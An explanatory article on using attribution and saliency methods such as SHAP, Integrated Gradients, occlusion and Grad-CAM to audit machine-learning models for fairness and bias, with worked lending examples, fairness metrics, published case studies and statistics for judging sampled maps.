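# Using attribution and saliency methods to evaluate fairness and bias in models

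## Attribution maps and measures of bias

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a comment or the fields of a loan application. An attribution map displays the scores on the input, as a heatmap over an image or as shading on words. Researchers built most of the common methods in the 2010s to understand and debug neural networks, which perform too many calculations for a person to follow. Auditors now also use them to study bias, for example to check whether a hiring model relies on an applicant's sex, or whether a hate-speech filter flags comments because they contain the word "Muslim".

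*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes explanation and fairness as two largely independent fields. Most fairness measures record group disparity, a difference in a model's outputs or error rates between groups defined by a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, on which decisions should not depend. Attribution scores bear on reliance, the degree to which a model's output depends on a given feature, and a model can show reliance without group disparity or the reverse.

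### Scores that add up to an output

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a model $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ as a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$. Each $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$ relative to a baseline input $x'$, which represents the absence of information. People who blame an outcome on a cause tacitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause, and the baseline makes this comparison explicit.

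A small linear model shows how this works. Suppose a lender scores applicants with

$$f(x) = 10 + 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4x_3,$$

where $x_1$ is yearly income in tens of thousands of dollars, $x_2$ is the number of missed payments, and $x_3$ is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. The average income is 5, the average number of missed payments is 2, and half of the applicants belong to group B. The average score is therefore $10 + 10 - 6 + 2 = 16$. One applicant from group B earns $60,000 and has missed one payment, which gives her a score of $10 + 12 - 3 + 4 = 23$, seven points above the average.

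Multiplying each weight by the applicant's distance from the average splits up those seven points:

- income: $2 \times (6 - 5) = 2$
- missed payments: $-3 \times (1 - 2) = 3$
- group: $4 \times (1 - 0.5) = 2$

The contributions sum to 7, and $16 + 7 = 23$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give this rule as the linear case of their method SHAP. (Their corollary prints the intercept, here 10, as the starting value. The sum works only from the mean output, here 16, which is the base value in their general definition.)

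With an all-zero input as the baseline instead, the same applicant's contributions are 12, −3 and 4, which sum to 13, the difference between her score of 23 and $f(0) = 10$. Her missed payment now counts against her, because one missed payment is worse than none, although it is better than the average of two. The choice of baseline matters even more for the protected attribute. An applicant from group A has $x_3 = 0$, so the group column always contributes zero against this baseline. An auditor who inspected only group A's applicants this way would find no reliance on group, even though changing the group moves every score by four points. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every additive method needs a reference point, and they ask researchers to report which one they used.

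### How the main methods compute scores

A linear model applies the same feature weights to every input. A neural network has no such fixed feature weights, and attribution methods differ in what they use instead.

The input gradient uses the slope of the output at the input in question. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated an image classifier near one image $I_0$ by a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$:

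$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Their saliency map shows the size of the gradient $w$ at each pixel, taking the largest value across the colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot. Computing the map takes only one backward pass through the network. Its weakness is that the gradient describes only how the score responds to small changes in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1.

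Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

where $g_i(\alpha)$ is the slope of $F$ with respect to feature $i$ at the point that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in the output. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. For images the usual baseline is a black picture, and for text an all-zero word vector.

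SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in a set $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ among $d$ features is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

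where $N$ is the set of all features. In words: reveal the features one at a time in random order, note how much the expected output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. The scores sum to the difference between the output and the mean output. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features, beyond which analysts generally sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

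The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be unknown. The interventional version fills in unknown features with values from reference data, regardless of the known values. The conditional version averages over cases that share the known values, so if postcode is known and income is not, it fills in incomes typical of that postcode. The two versions agree in general only when the features are independent, and protected attributes are seldom independent of other personal data.

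Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball", after the ball that was still in view. The score of a patch $p$ is

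$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered}).$$

Occlusion scores need not sum to the model's output. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), setting either feature to zero removes the whole output, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 1, and the total is twice the output. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give each feature a score of 1/2, so the total equals the output. Occlusion scores can also be too low when regions are redundant, because if either of two regions is enough to produce the output, covering one of them changes nothing and both score zero.

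Grad-CAM is specific to convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids of numbers called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its maps respond to meaningful parts of objects and still record where those parts are. The method averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$, and then uses the averages as weights:

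$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr).$$

Grad-CAM uses a ReLU to remove every region that counts against the class, so a map for "hire" leaves out whatever lowered the score. The map is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. Each cell spans 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide, which may be too wide to separate an eye from the make-up around it.

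On the lender's model the methods give these scores for the applicant from group B:

| Method | Income | Missed payments | Group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2 | −3 | 4 | 3 (no meaning) |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 12 | −3 | 4 | 13 = 23 − 10 |
| Integrated Gradients, average baseline | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 = 23 − 16 |
| SHAP, interventional | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 = 23 − 16 |
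| Occlusion with average values | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 = 23 − 16 |

The last three rows agree because the model is linear. They would generally differ for a neural network, and methods also vary in fidelity, which is how closely their scores match what the model computes. When scores sum to an output, analysts can average them within groups and divide a gap in average output between groups among the features.

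Auditors of text models often want one number for how much a model relies on identity words. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate-speech detection, uses the attribution score with the largest absolute value among the words in a comment that signal race, gender or religion.

### Measures of bias

Let $\hat{Y} = 1$ stand for a positive decision such as a loan approval, $Y = 1$ for the favourable true outcome such as repayment, and $A$ for the protected attribute. The demographic parity difference is the gap in approval rates:

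$$\bigl|\Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0) - \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1)\bigr|.$$

If a lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the difference is 15 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give two objections to defining fairness as zero difference. A lender could reach zero difference by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. And if the groups repay at different rates, a perfect predictor would violate the definition.

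Equalized odds holds when a model has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. The true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of people with the unfavourable outcome whom it approves. In an example from *Fairness Metrics* (2020), the true positive rate is 0.7 for an orange group and 0.4 for a blue group, and the false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.4 respectively, so the model violates both conditions. It approves blue applicants less often than orange ones when they have the favourable outcome and more often when they have the unfavourable one. A weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

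With more than two groups, Wang and colleagues add up each group's distance from the average:

$$\mathrm{Disp} = \sum_{g}\bigl|\text{metric}_g - \overline{\text{metric}}\bigr|.$$

For two groups this is simply the gap between them.

Individual fairness starts from single cases. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) as the principle that a model should treat two people alike if they are alike for the purpose of the task, and showed that equal approval rates can coexist with blatant unfairness to individuals. The difficulty is to say who counts as alike. A counterfactual swap avoids it by changing only the group signalled in an input and measuring how the output changes. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) applies the idea to pairs of sentences with the same structure and the same negativity, which a fair detector should rate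 as equally hateful. Wang and colleagues turn the swap into a score for each text $x$ that mentions group $g$:

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \Bigl|f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \frac{1}{|G| - 1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat{y}}\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr)\Bigr|.$$

Here $f_{\hat{y}}$ is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the original text, $G$ is the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the text with its identity words replaced by those of group $g'$. If a comment about Muslims has a 0.80 probability of being toxic, and the versions about Christians and Jews have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.70, which average 0.65, the individual unfairness is $0.80 - 0.65 = 0.15$.

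The swap measures how much a model relies on the group attribute, though fairness researchers use it as a fairness measure. In the lender's model, it changes every score by four points, the weight on the group column. (SHAP gave that column only 2, because the average baseline lies halfway between the groups.) The swap also holds every other input fixed. Popoola and Sheppard define counterfactual fairness in a stricter, causal sense, which requires the prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes along with everything it affects. If income depends on group membership, for example, it would change too.

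### Reliance without disparity, and disparity without reliance

Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not remove disparity, because other columns, called proxy features, carry information about it. Hardt and colleagues call this problem "redundant encodings". *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives education and income as typical cases, since past discrimination has left groups with different levels of both. A disparity can also arise from outside the data about a person. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, recounts Lambrecht and Tucker's study of an online advertisement for jobs in science and technology. The advertiser set it up to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it because showing advertisements to women cost more.

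Hardt and colleagues construct a case in which a single change to a model reverses the verdicts of the two toolkits. The protected attribute $A$ is 1 for half of the applicants and −1 for the rest. Wealth, $X_3$, is higher on average in the first group, and the chance of repaying depends on wealth alone. One lender uses wealth as the score. Another uses $X_3 - A$, which subtracts a point from the richer group and adds one to the poorer. If both approve everyone with a score above zero, the distributions in the paper imply these rates:

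| | Score $X_3$ | Score $X_3 - A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score when $A$ alone is swapped | 0 | 2 |
| True positive rate, richer / poorer group | 0.98 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| False positive rate, richer / poorer group | 0.50 / 0.02 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| Approval rate, richer / poorer group | 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.76 / 0.24 |

The wealth score does not use group membership, yet it rejects half of the good borrowers in the poorer group and almost none in the richer group. The adjusted score uses group membership for every applicant, and its error rates are the same for both groups. An auditor who looked only at the attribution to $A$ would find bias only in the adjusted score, while one who looked only at equalized odds would find it only in the wealth score.

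"Without disparity" always refers to a particular measure. With the adjusted score, the lender still approves 76% of the richer group and 24% of the poorer, because 88% of the richer group repay and only 12% of the poorer do. The lender could equalize approval rates by shifting the cut-offs further, but the error rates would then differ between the groups. When repayment rates differ, no useful score can equalize both approval rates and error rates.

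The attributions for the wealth score also depend on the version of SHAP. The interventional version gives $A$ an attribution of zero because changing $A$ does not change the model's output. In the conditional version, learning that someone belongs to the richer group raises the expected score by 1.76 when their wealth is unknown, and $A$ receives half of that, 0.88. An auditor who reads this number as reliance would wrongly conclude that the model uses $A$. The interventional version is therefore safer for measuring reliance. The conditional version mixes reliance with correlation, though that may help someone looking for proxies.

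In trained models, too, reliance on identity words and disparity in errors can move in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to detect toxic comments and tried to reduce its bias by adding training comments with the identity words swapped. For race, the model became less sensitive to the identity words, with average individual unfairness falling from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But the disparity in false positive rates between comments about Black people and comments about white people rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points, and the disparity in false negative rates rose from 10.04 to 18.45. Popoola and Sheppard describe the opposite pattern in a hypothetical lender that approves two applicants who are identical except for their group, but penalizes debt more heavily in one and rewards income more generously in the other. The difference would appear in the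 attributions but not in the decisions.

### Why auditors want maps

Even if attribution does not measure disparity, an attribution map may suggest its cause, which is one reason to use it in a fairness audit. Equalized odds and demographic parity depend only on the outcomes, the groups and the model's decisions, and Hardt and colleagues prove that such criteria cannot distinguish some very different models. They compare a lender whose score is based on wealth with one whose score adds together an applicant's financial activity and the language spoken at home, a stand-in for ethnicity. The two scores produce exactly the same joint statistics of score, group and repayment, so no test built on those statistics can tell them apart. Attribution scores would distinguish them, because one relies on wealth and the other partly on language. Hardt and colleagues are cautious about how much this settles,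 because someone still has to decide what each column means and how it came to be related to the group, which cannot be calculated from the data.

A suggested cause of bias is most useful when no suitable test data exist. Google PAIR's 2022 tutorial *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* compares two classifiers of cats and dogs that perform about equally well on 50 test images. One had learned to detect a watermark that appeared on every cat picture in its training data. It classifies nearly all photographs without watermarks as dogs, so testing it on such photographs would expose the fault, but an auditor may not have them or know to collect them. Covering the watermarked corner of a single cat picture also points to the problem, because the prediction changes to "dog".

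Auditors also use attribution maps because group labels are often missing. To compute a gap in error rates, an auditor must know the group and true outcome of each person in the test data, and many organisations never record race or religion. An attribution map needs only the model and one input. Small datasets also make fairness hard to measure. Using LinkedIn biographies labelled by occupation, Jourdan found that standard fairness metrics gave inconsistent results when data were scarce, and turned to explanation methods partly for that reason.

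Evaluating bias with attribution maps still requires information about groups. Someone must recognise that a highlighted headscarf, first name or postcode signals a group, and Wang and colleagues had to choose a list of identity words before they could score reliance on them. Even a correct map of every input would not show whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another, because that comparison requires group labels.

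## What a handful of inspected maps can show

An audit with attribution maps usually starts by inspecting a few of them. These can show that a problem sometimes occurs but not how common it is, just as a medical case report can establish that a drug sometimes causes a rash but not how many patients will get one.

### Doctors and nurses

In an early example, from the paper that introduced Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues further trained VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained to recognise everyday objects, to tell doctors from nurses. They collected the 250 most relevant pictures for each class from a popular image search engine. The classifier did well on validation images from the same search engine but was only 82% accurate on the test set. In a longer version of the paper, they add that they had balanced the test set by sex across the two classes.

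Grad-CAM maps of the classifier's predictions highlighted faces and hairstyles, and Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned a gender stereotype. It mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the image search results used for training, men appeared in 78% of the pictures of doctors and women in 93% of the pictures of nurses. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set while keeping the number of images per class the same. After retraining, the classifier's test accuracy rose to 90%.

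The appendix shows maps from both classifiers for three photographs. Both classifiers correctly labelled the nurse in one photograph, but the maps highlighted the face before rebalancing and the short sleeves afterwards. The first classifier labelled the doctors in the other two photographs as nurses, and its maps highlighted the face and hairstyle. The second classifier labelled them correctly, and its maps highlighted a white coat and a stethoscope.

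The accuracies indicate the size of the problem better than the maps do. A rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for $(78 + 93)/2 = 85.5\%$ of the search results. On the balanced test set it would be right only half the time, assuming equal numbers of doctors and nurses. The first classifier scored 82% there, so it must have used more than sex. If it decided a share $r$ of the test images by sex alone and got all the others right, its accuracy would be $1 - r/2$, which puts $r$ at 36%. Any other mistakes would make $r$ smaller. Someone generalising from the three published maps, which all highlight the face, could easily have guessed a much higher share.

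The gain from rebalancing suggests that the lopsided training set caused some of the errors. It is weaker evidence that the maps were useful, because counting the men and women in the training images would have suggested the same remedy. Selvaraju and colleagues report each classifier's overall accuracy but no error rates by sex, so the size of the disparity between men and women is unknown both before and after rebalancing. They call the experiment a proof of concept, and other researchers later rebuilt the task with known amounts of bias.

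### Twelve faces and four averages

Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, used maps to investigate a disparity they had already measured. They assembled FARFACE, a set of 6,579 photographs of cricketers from eight countries, and tested how well five face-analysis systems predicted a player's sex. Deepface, an open-source system, was right for 99.9% of the men and 76% of the women from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, but for only 26% of the women from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies.

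To find out why, the researchers made Grad-CAM maps of Deepface's predictions and published 12, in four rows of three, that they describe as representative. When the system labelled a face male, the map highlighted a narrow band from the forehead to the mouth, brightest at the nose. When it labelled a face female, the highlighted region varied from picture to picture, and the researchers call it random. They write that these observations hold for the whole dataset, and offer as support a final column showing the average map for each row.

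The published counts and accuracies imply how many photographs fall into each category:

| Player and prediction | Maps shown | Photographs in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Men labelled male | 3 | 5,643 |
| Women labelled male | 3 | 407 |
| Women labelled female | 3 | 524 |
| Men labelled female | 3 | 5 |

The average map adds a good deal for the men labelled male. If it covers all 5,643 photographs, a bright nose in it cannot be an accident of which three maps the researchers printed. The average for the men labelled female adds almost nothing, because it covers about five photographs, three of which are already in the row.

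An average map also hides how much the individual maps vary, which readers need to know to judge whether the highlighted regions are random. If half of the maps highlight only the left eye and half only the right, their average shows both eyes at half strength. The average would look the same if every map highlighted both eyes at half strength. Readers would need a measure of spread to distinguish these cases, such as the standard deviation at each point of the face, but the column includes neither that nor the number of images.

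The four rows are more informative than a figure with only correct predictions because they include incorrect ones. The maps for women labelled male show the same band as the maps for men labelled male, so the pattern goes with the predicted label, not the person's sex. The figure is therefore poor evidence that Deepface processes men's and women's faces differently. It also leaves the largest disparity unexplained. Deepface mislabelled 74% of the women in one group of countries and 24% in the other, but Jaiswal and colleagues found the same patterns in both groups.

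The researchers then trained Deepface further on 32 photographs, two of each sex from each country. On a separate test set, its accuracy for women rose from 70% to 99.6% in the first group of countries and from 30% to 80.4% in the second. For men, it fell from 100% in both groups to 93.3% in the first and 96.7% in the second. Afterwards, the maps for faces labelled female highlighted the area around the nose. As with the doctors and nurses, the remedy was a more balanced set of photographs, and the error rates alone would have justified trying it.

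### What an example establishes

If an attribution method has high fidelity, one map is enough to show that a region contributed to one output. Such a map can refute a claim that a model never uses faces, or suggest what to look for, as the maps of doctors and nurses did.

A handful of inspected maps can't establish how often the pattern occurs or whether it occurs more in one group than another. A highlighted region also doesn't necessarily change a decision. In the photograph of the nurse, the two classifiers relied on different regions but gave the same correct label.

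Linking a highlighted region to a protected attribute requires separate evidence. A face, for example, carries information about sex, age, skin colour and expression. Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty with brain scans in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*. Their maps for Alzheimer's disease highlighted the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, which differ with dementia but also with age and sex. In their training data, the patients were on average five years older than the healthy participants, and 51% of the patients were women, compared with 66% of the healthy participants. The researchers warn that the highlighted regions may partly reflect these differences.

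Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, made a more systematic check of research on programs that learn to play video games. They found 46 claims about such programs in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. In one of the games, Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested the popular idea that the program had learned to aim at such gaps. But when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the highlight did not move with the gap.

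They recommend writing each claim in a fixed form: a concept is highlighted, so the model has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For the first classifier of doctors and nurses, the claim might be that faces and hair are highlighted, so the classifier has learned to recognise sex and therefore mislabels female doctors more often than male ones. An auditor can check the last part by counting errors, without looking at another map.

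### How the choice of maps misleads

If a pattern occurs in 10% of a model's maps, someone who looks through 200 maps will find about 20 examples, more than enough for a figure with 12. Twelve maps drawn at random would all show the pattern only about once in a trillion draws. A reader who sees only the figure cannot tell whether its maps were handpicked or drawn at random. *Grad-CAM* describes one set of pictures of everyday scenes as randomly sampled, but gives no rule for choosing the three photographs of doctors and nurses.

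*Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research, calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" but accepts chosen examples as illustrations. Outsiders may be unable to detect cherry-picking afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations that, unlike attribution maps, describe how an input would have to change for the decision to change. It concludes that cherry-picking can look the same as ordinary variation, even to outsiders who know a lot about the procedure, and that rules set in advance work better than checks after the fact. For attribution maps, such a rule could be as simple as taking the first 50 photographs from a shuffled list.

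Inspecting maps only from wrong predictions, or only from correct ones, can also mislead an auditor. Imagine a classifier that mislabels 100 of 1,000 photographs, with the face highlighted in 90 of the errors. An auditor who inspects only errors might blame the face. But if the face is also highlighted in 810 of the 900 correct predictions, the rate is 90% in both sets, and the pattern does not distinguish errors from correct predictions. Inspecting only correct predictions can hide a bias. Where 93% of nurses are women, a classifier that relies on sex will label most nurses correctly, so maps that highlight their faces may look harmless.

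Showing equal numbers of examples can also mislead. The FARFACE figure has three maps of women labelled male and three of men labelled female, although the first mistake happened about 80 times as often as the second. Readers need the number of times each mistake happened as well as examples of it.

Readers' prior knowledge also affects how they interpret a map. Someone who knows that a photograph of a female doctor was labelled "nurse" expects to find the face highlighted, and may interpret an ambiguous map that way. Atrey and colleagues found that researchers' expectations strongly shaped how they interpreted saliency maps. In the longer version of *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes by hand to mark where each classifier's focus was correct or incorrect. The boxes make the figure easier to follow, but they record the researchers' judgement rather than a measurement.

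Knowing the prediction can have a similar effect. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, found that saliency maps led people to assume the AI was right and agree with it even when it was wrong. Auditors can hide the prediction and the model's identity until the reader has recorded a judgement. A person's sex is harder to hide in a photograph of a face, but an auditor could copy the highlighted region onto a standard outline of a face and show the reader only that.

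Finally, a map means little without something to compare it with. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that some methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that feature attribution, among other techniques, can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The nose is usually near the centre of a photograph cropped to the face, so the band in the FARFACE maps would be more convincing if a network with random weights did not also produce it. The maps of doctors and nurses are stronger in this respect because Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to two classifiers using the same photographs, and it highlighted different regions for each.

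### Bounds from a random sample

A small random sample does put limits on how common a pattern is. Suppose an auditor draws 12 maps at random and finds the pattern in all of them. If the pattern occurs in a share $p$ of all maps, the chance of this result is $p^{12}$. The lowest rate that is still compatible with it, at the usual 5% threshold, satisfies

$$p^{12} = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78.$$

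If all 12 inspected maps show the pattern, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its true rate is about 78%, because a lower rate would produce 12 out of 12 less than 5% of the time. The auditor can reasonably say that the pattern occurs in most maps, but not in all of them, since more than a fifth could still lack it.

The same reasoning applies when a pattern never appears. If it occurs at rate $p$, the chance that 20 random maps all lack it is $(1 - p)^{20}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p \approx 0.14$. An auditor who finds no highlighted headscarves in 20 random maps for images of people wearing them has not shown that the model ignores headscarves, because they could still be highlighted in up to about one in seven such maps.

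| Random maps inspected | If all show the pattern, true rate is at least | If none show it, true rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 12 | 78% | 22% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 300 | 99% | 1% |

A few exceptions weaken the result substantially. If 9 of 12 maps show the pattern, the lower bound drops to 47%, and the auditor can no longer say that the pattern occurs in most maps. Each bound applies only to the population sampled, so the auditor cannot use a random sample of errors to draw conclusions about correct predictions. Comparing two groups requires a formal test and usually many more maps.

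These bounds do not apply to hand-picked maps, because the calculation assumes that the auditor saw a random sample. When a person picks 12 maps because they show a pattern, all 12 will show it whether the true rate is 90% or 1%, as long as 12 such maps exist. The 12 FARFACE maps come from 6,579 photographs. If nothing is known about how the researchers chose them, we can be certain only that the patterns occur in those 12, or 0.2% of the dataset. (The average maps are separate evidence and do not depend on this choice.) The researchers' impression that the 12 maps are "representative" of the others may well be right, but it does not establish a rate.

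Even a random sample loses its bound if the auditor looks at the maps first and then decides what to count. Suppose that 20 unrelated features, such as glasses, collars and backgrounds, are each highlighted in 78% of all maps. For any one of them, the chance of appearing in all 12 sampled maps is 5%. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

If an auditor notices that feature and then reports a lower bound of 78%, the method can be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

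The solution is to form a hypothesis on one set of maps and test it on another. The first set, called an exploratory sample, can be small and hand-picked. The second is for a confirmatory test, which uses fresh data, with the hypothesis and the measure fixed beforehand. For example, after seeing the three maps of doctors and nurses, an auditor could write down what counts as a highlighted face, draw 59 new photographs at random, and count the maps that meet that definition.

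### Whether two readers see the same thing

These calculations depend on everyone agreeing on whether a map shows the pattern. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, tested whether specialists give the same name to a highlighted area. They applied occlusion to a model that detects lung cancer in CT scans and showed the maps for 20 cases to 36 radiologists, who marked areas and described them in their own words. Grouping nearby marks gave 41 distinct areas. All the radiologists who had marked an area agreed on its main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only five of the 41 (12%).

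Unanimity is a strict standard with about 25 annotations per area. If each radiologist independently gave the usual label 90% of the time, all 25 would agree in only 7% of areas. The average agreement rates are more informative. For benign cases, Gandomkar and colleagues report 72% agreement when the model was right and 66% when it was wrong. For malignant cases, the rates were 70% and 50%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Agreement was almost perfect for some blood vessels.

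The study's design probably added to the disagreement. The radiologists saw a single slice of each scan, although the shape of an object across several slices helps distinguish a nodule from a vessel. They wrote free text instead of choosing from a list. They also knew the model's decision. When the model had wrongly called a benign case malignant, they more often used words that suggest cancer, such as "spiculated" and "lobulated". The model's decision may have swayed them, or these cases may simply have looked more like cancer. Three such cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

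Other studies found better agreement on narrower questions. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists reviewed Grad-CAM maps for 912 images, judging whether the highlighted region matched a clinically significant tumour area and whether the map missed a suspicious region or highlighted anything irrelevant. Their answers were strongly consistent. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people ranked saliency maps of paintings. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W (0 for none, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.71 for the snake in a painting of Adam and Eve and 0.62 for "left foot" in Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx*. Both studies differ from the lung-screening study in many other ways, so the narrower questions may not explain the better agreement.

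Still, an auditor loses little by writing coding rules before anyone reads the maps. The Ingres painting contains three left feet, one of them severed, so a rule about feet would have to specify which ones count. In a bias audit, the rules might say whether a surgical cap counts as hair, and how much of the highlighted area must fall inside the face before the reader answers "yes". They should also include an answer for unclear maps, which readers will otherwise settle differently.

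A second reader, working alone with the same rules, shows whether the rules are clear enough. The percentage of maps on which the two agree can be deceptive when one answer is very common. Suppose each reader says that the face is highlighted in 90 of 100 maps, and they agree on 84. If they had answered at random with the same frequencies, they would have agreed on about 82, because $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

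$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two readers' score is only weak evidence that they are looking at the same thing.

Readers can also agree on what a map shows and be wrong about the model. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment in which 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. The researchers had an approximate right answer to compare with these judgments. People were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Such tests are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 128 that included any evaluation with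 people.

Disagreement between readers changes the bounds. If one reader finds a pattern in 12 of 12 random maps and the other finds it in only 10, the lower bound on the true rate is 78% by the first count and 56% by the second. An auditor who reports only the first reader's count hides that uncertainty.

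## Comparing attributions between groups

To compare groups, an auditor has to combine many individual explanations into one measure per group. With tabular data, auditors usually average each feature's attribution within each group. With images, researchers average whole maps and measure how much the averages overlap. Both approaches can use every case in a dataset, which avoids hand-picking maps, but averages can also hide differences.

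### Splitting a score gap among features

SHAP scores sum to the difference between a person's output and the mean output $\phi_0$, so for every applicant $x$

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(x).$$

Averaging this equation over group A, then over group B, and subtracting gives

$$E[f \mid A] - E[f \mid B] = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \bigl(E[\phi_i \mid A] - E[\phi_i \mid B]\bigr).$$

The mean output $\phi_0$ is the same for everyone, so it cancels in the difference between groups. The gap in mean output then equals the sum of the features' gaps in mean attribution. The same is true of Integrated Gradients if the auditor uses one baseline for both groups. With a separate baseline for each group, $\phi_0$ would not cancel, and the features' gaps would no longer sum to the gap in mean output.

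Take the lender's model $f(x) = 10 + 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4x_3$ again. Suppose that group A averages $55,000 in income and 1.5 missed payments, while group B averages $45,000 and 2.5. The mean scores are then 16.5 and 15.5.

| Feature | Mean attribution, group A | Mean attribution, group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Group | −2 | 2 | −4 |
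| Sum | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Income and missed payments favour group A by five points, and the group column favours group B by four, which leaves group A one point ahead. The table breaks down scores rather than approvals, and how much a one-point gap affects approvals depends on how many applicants score close to the cut-off.

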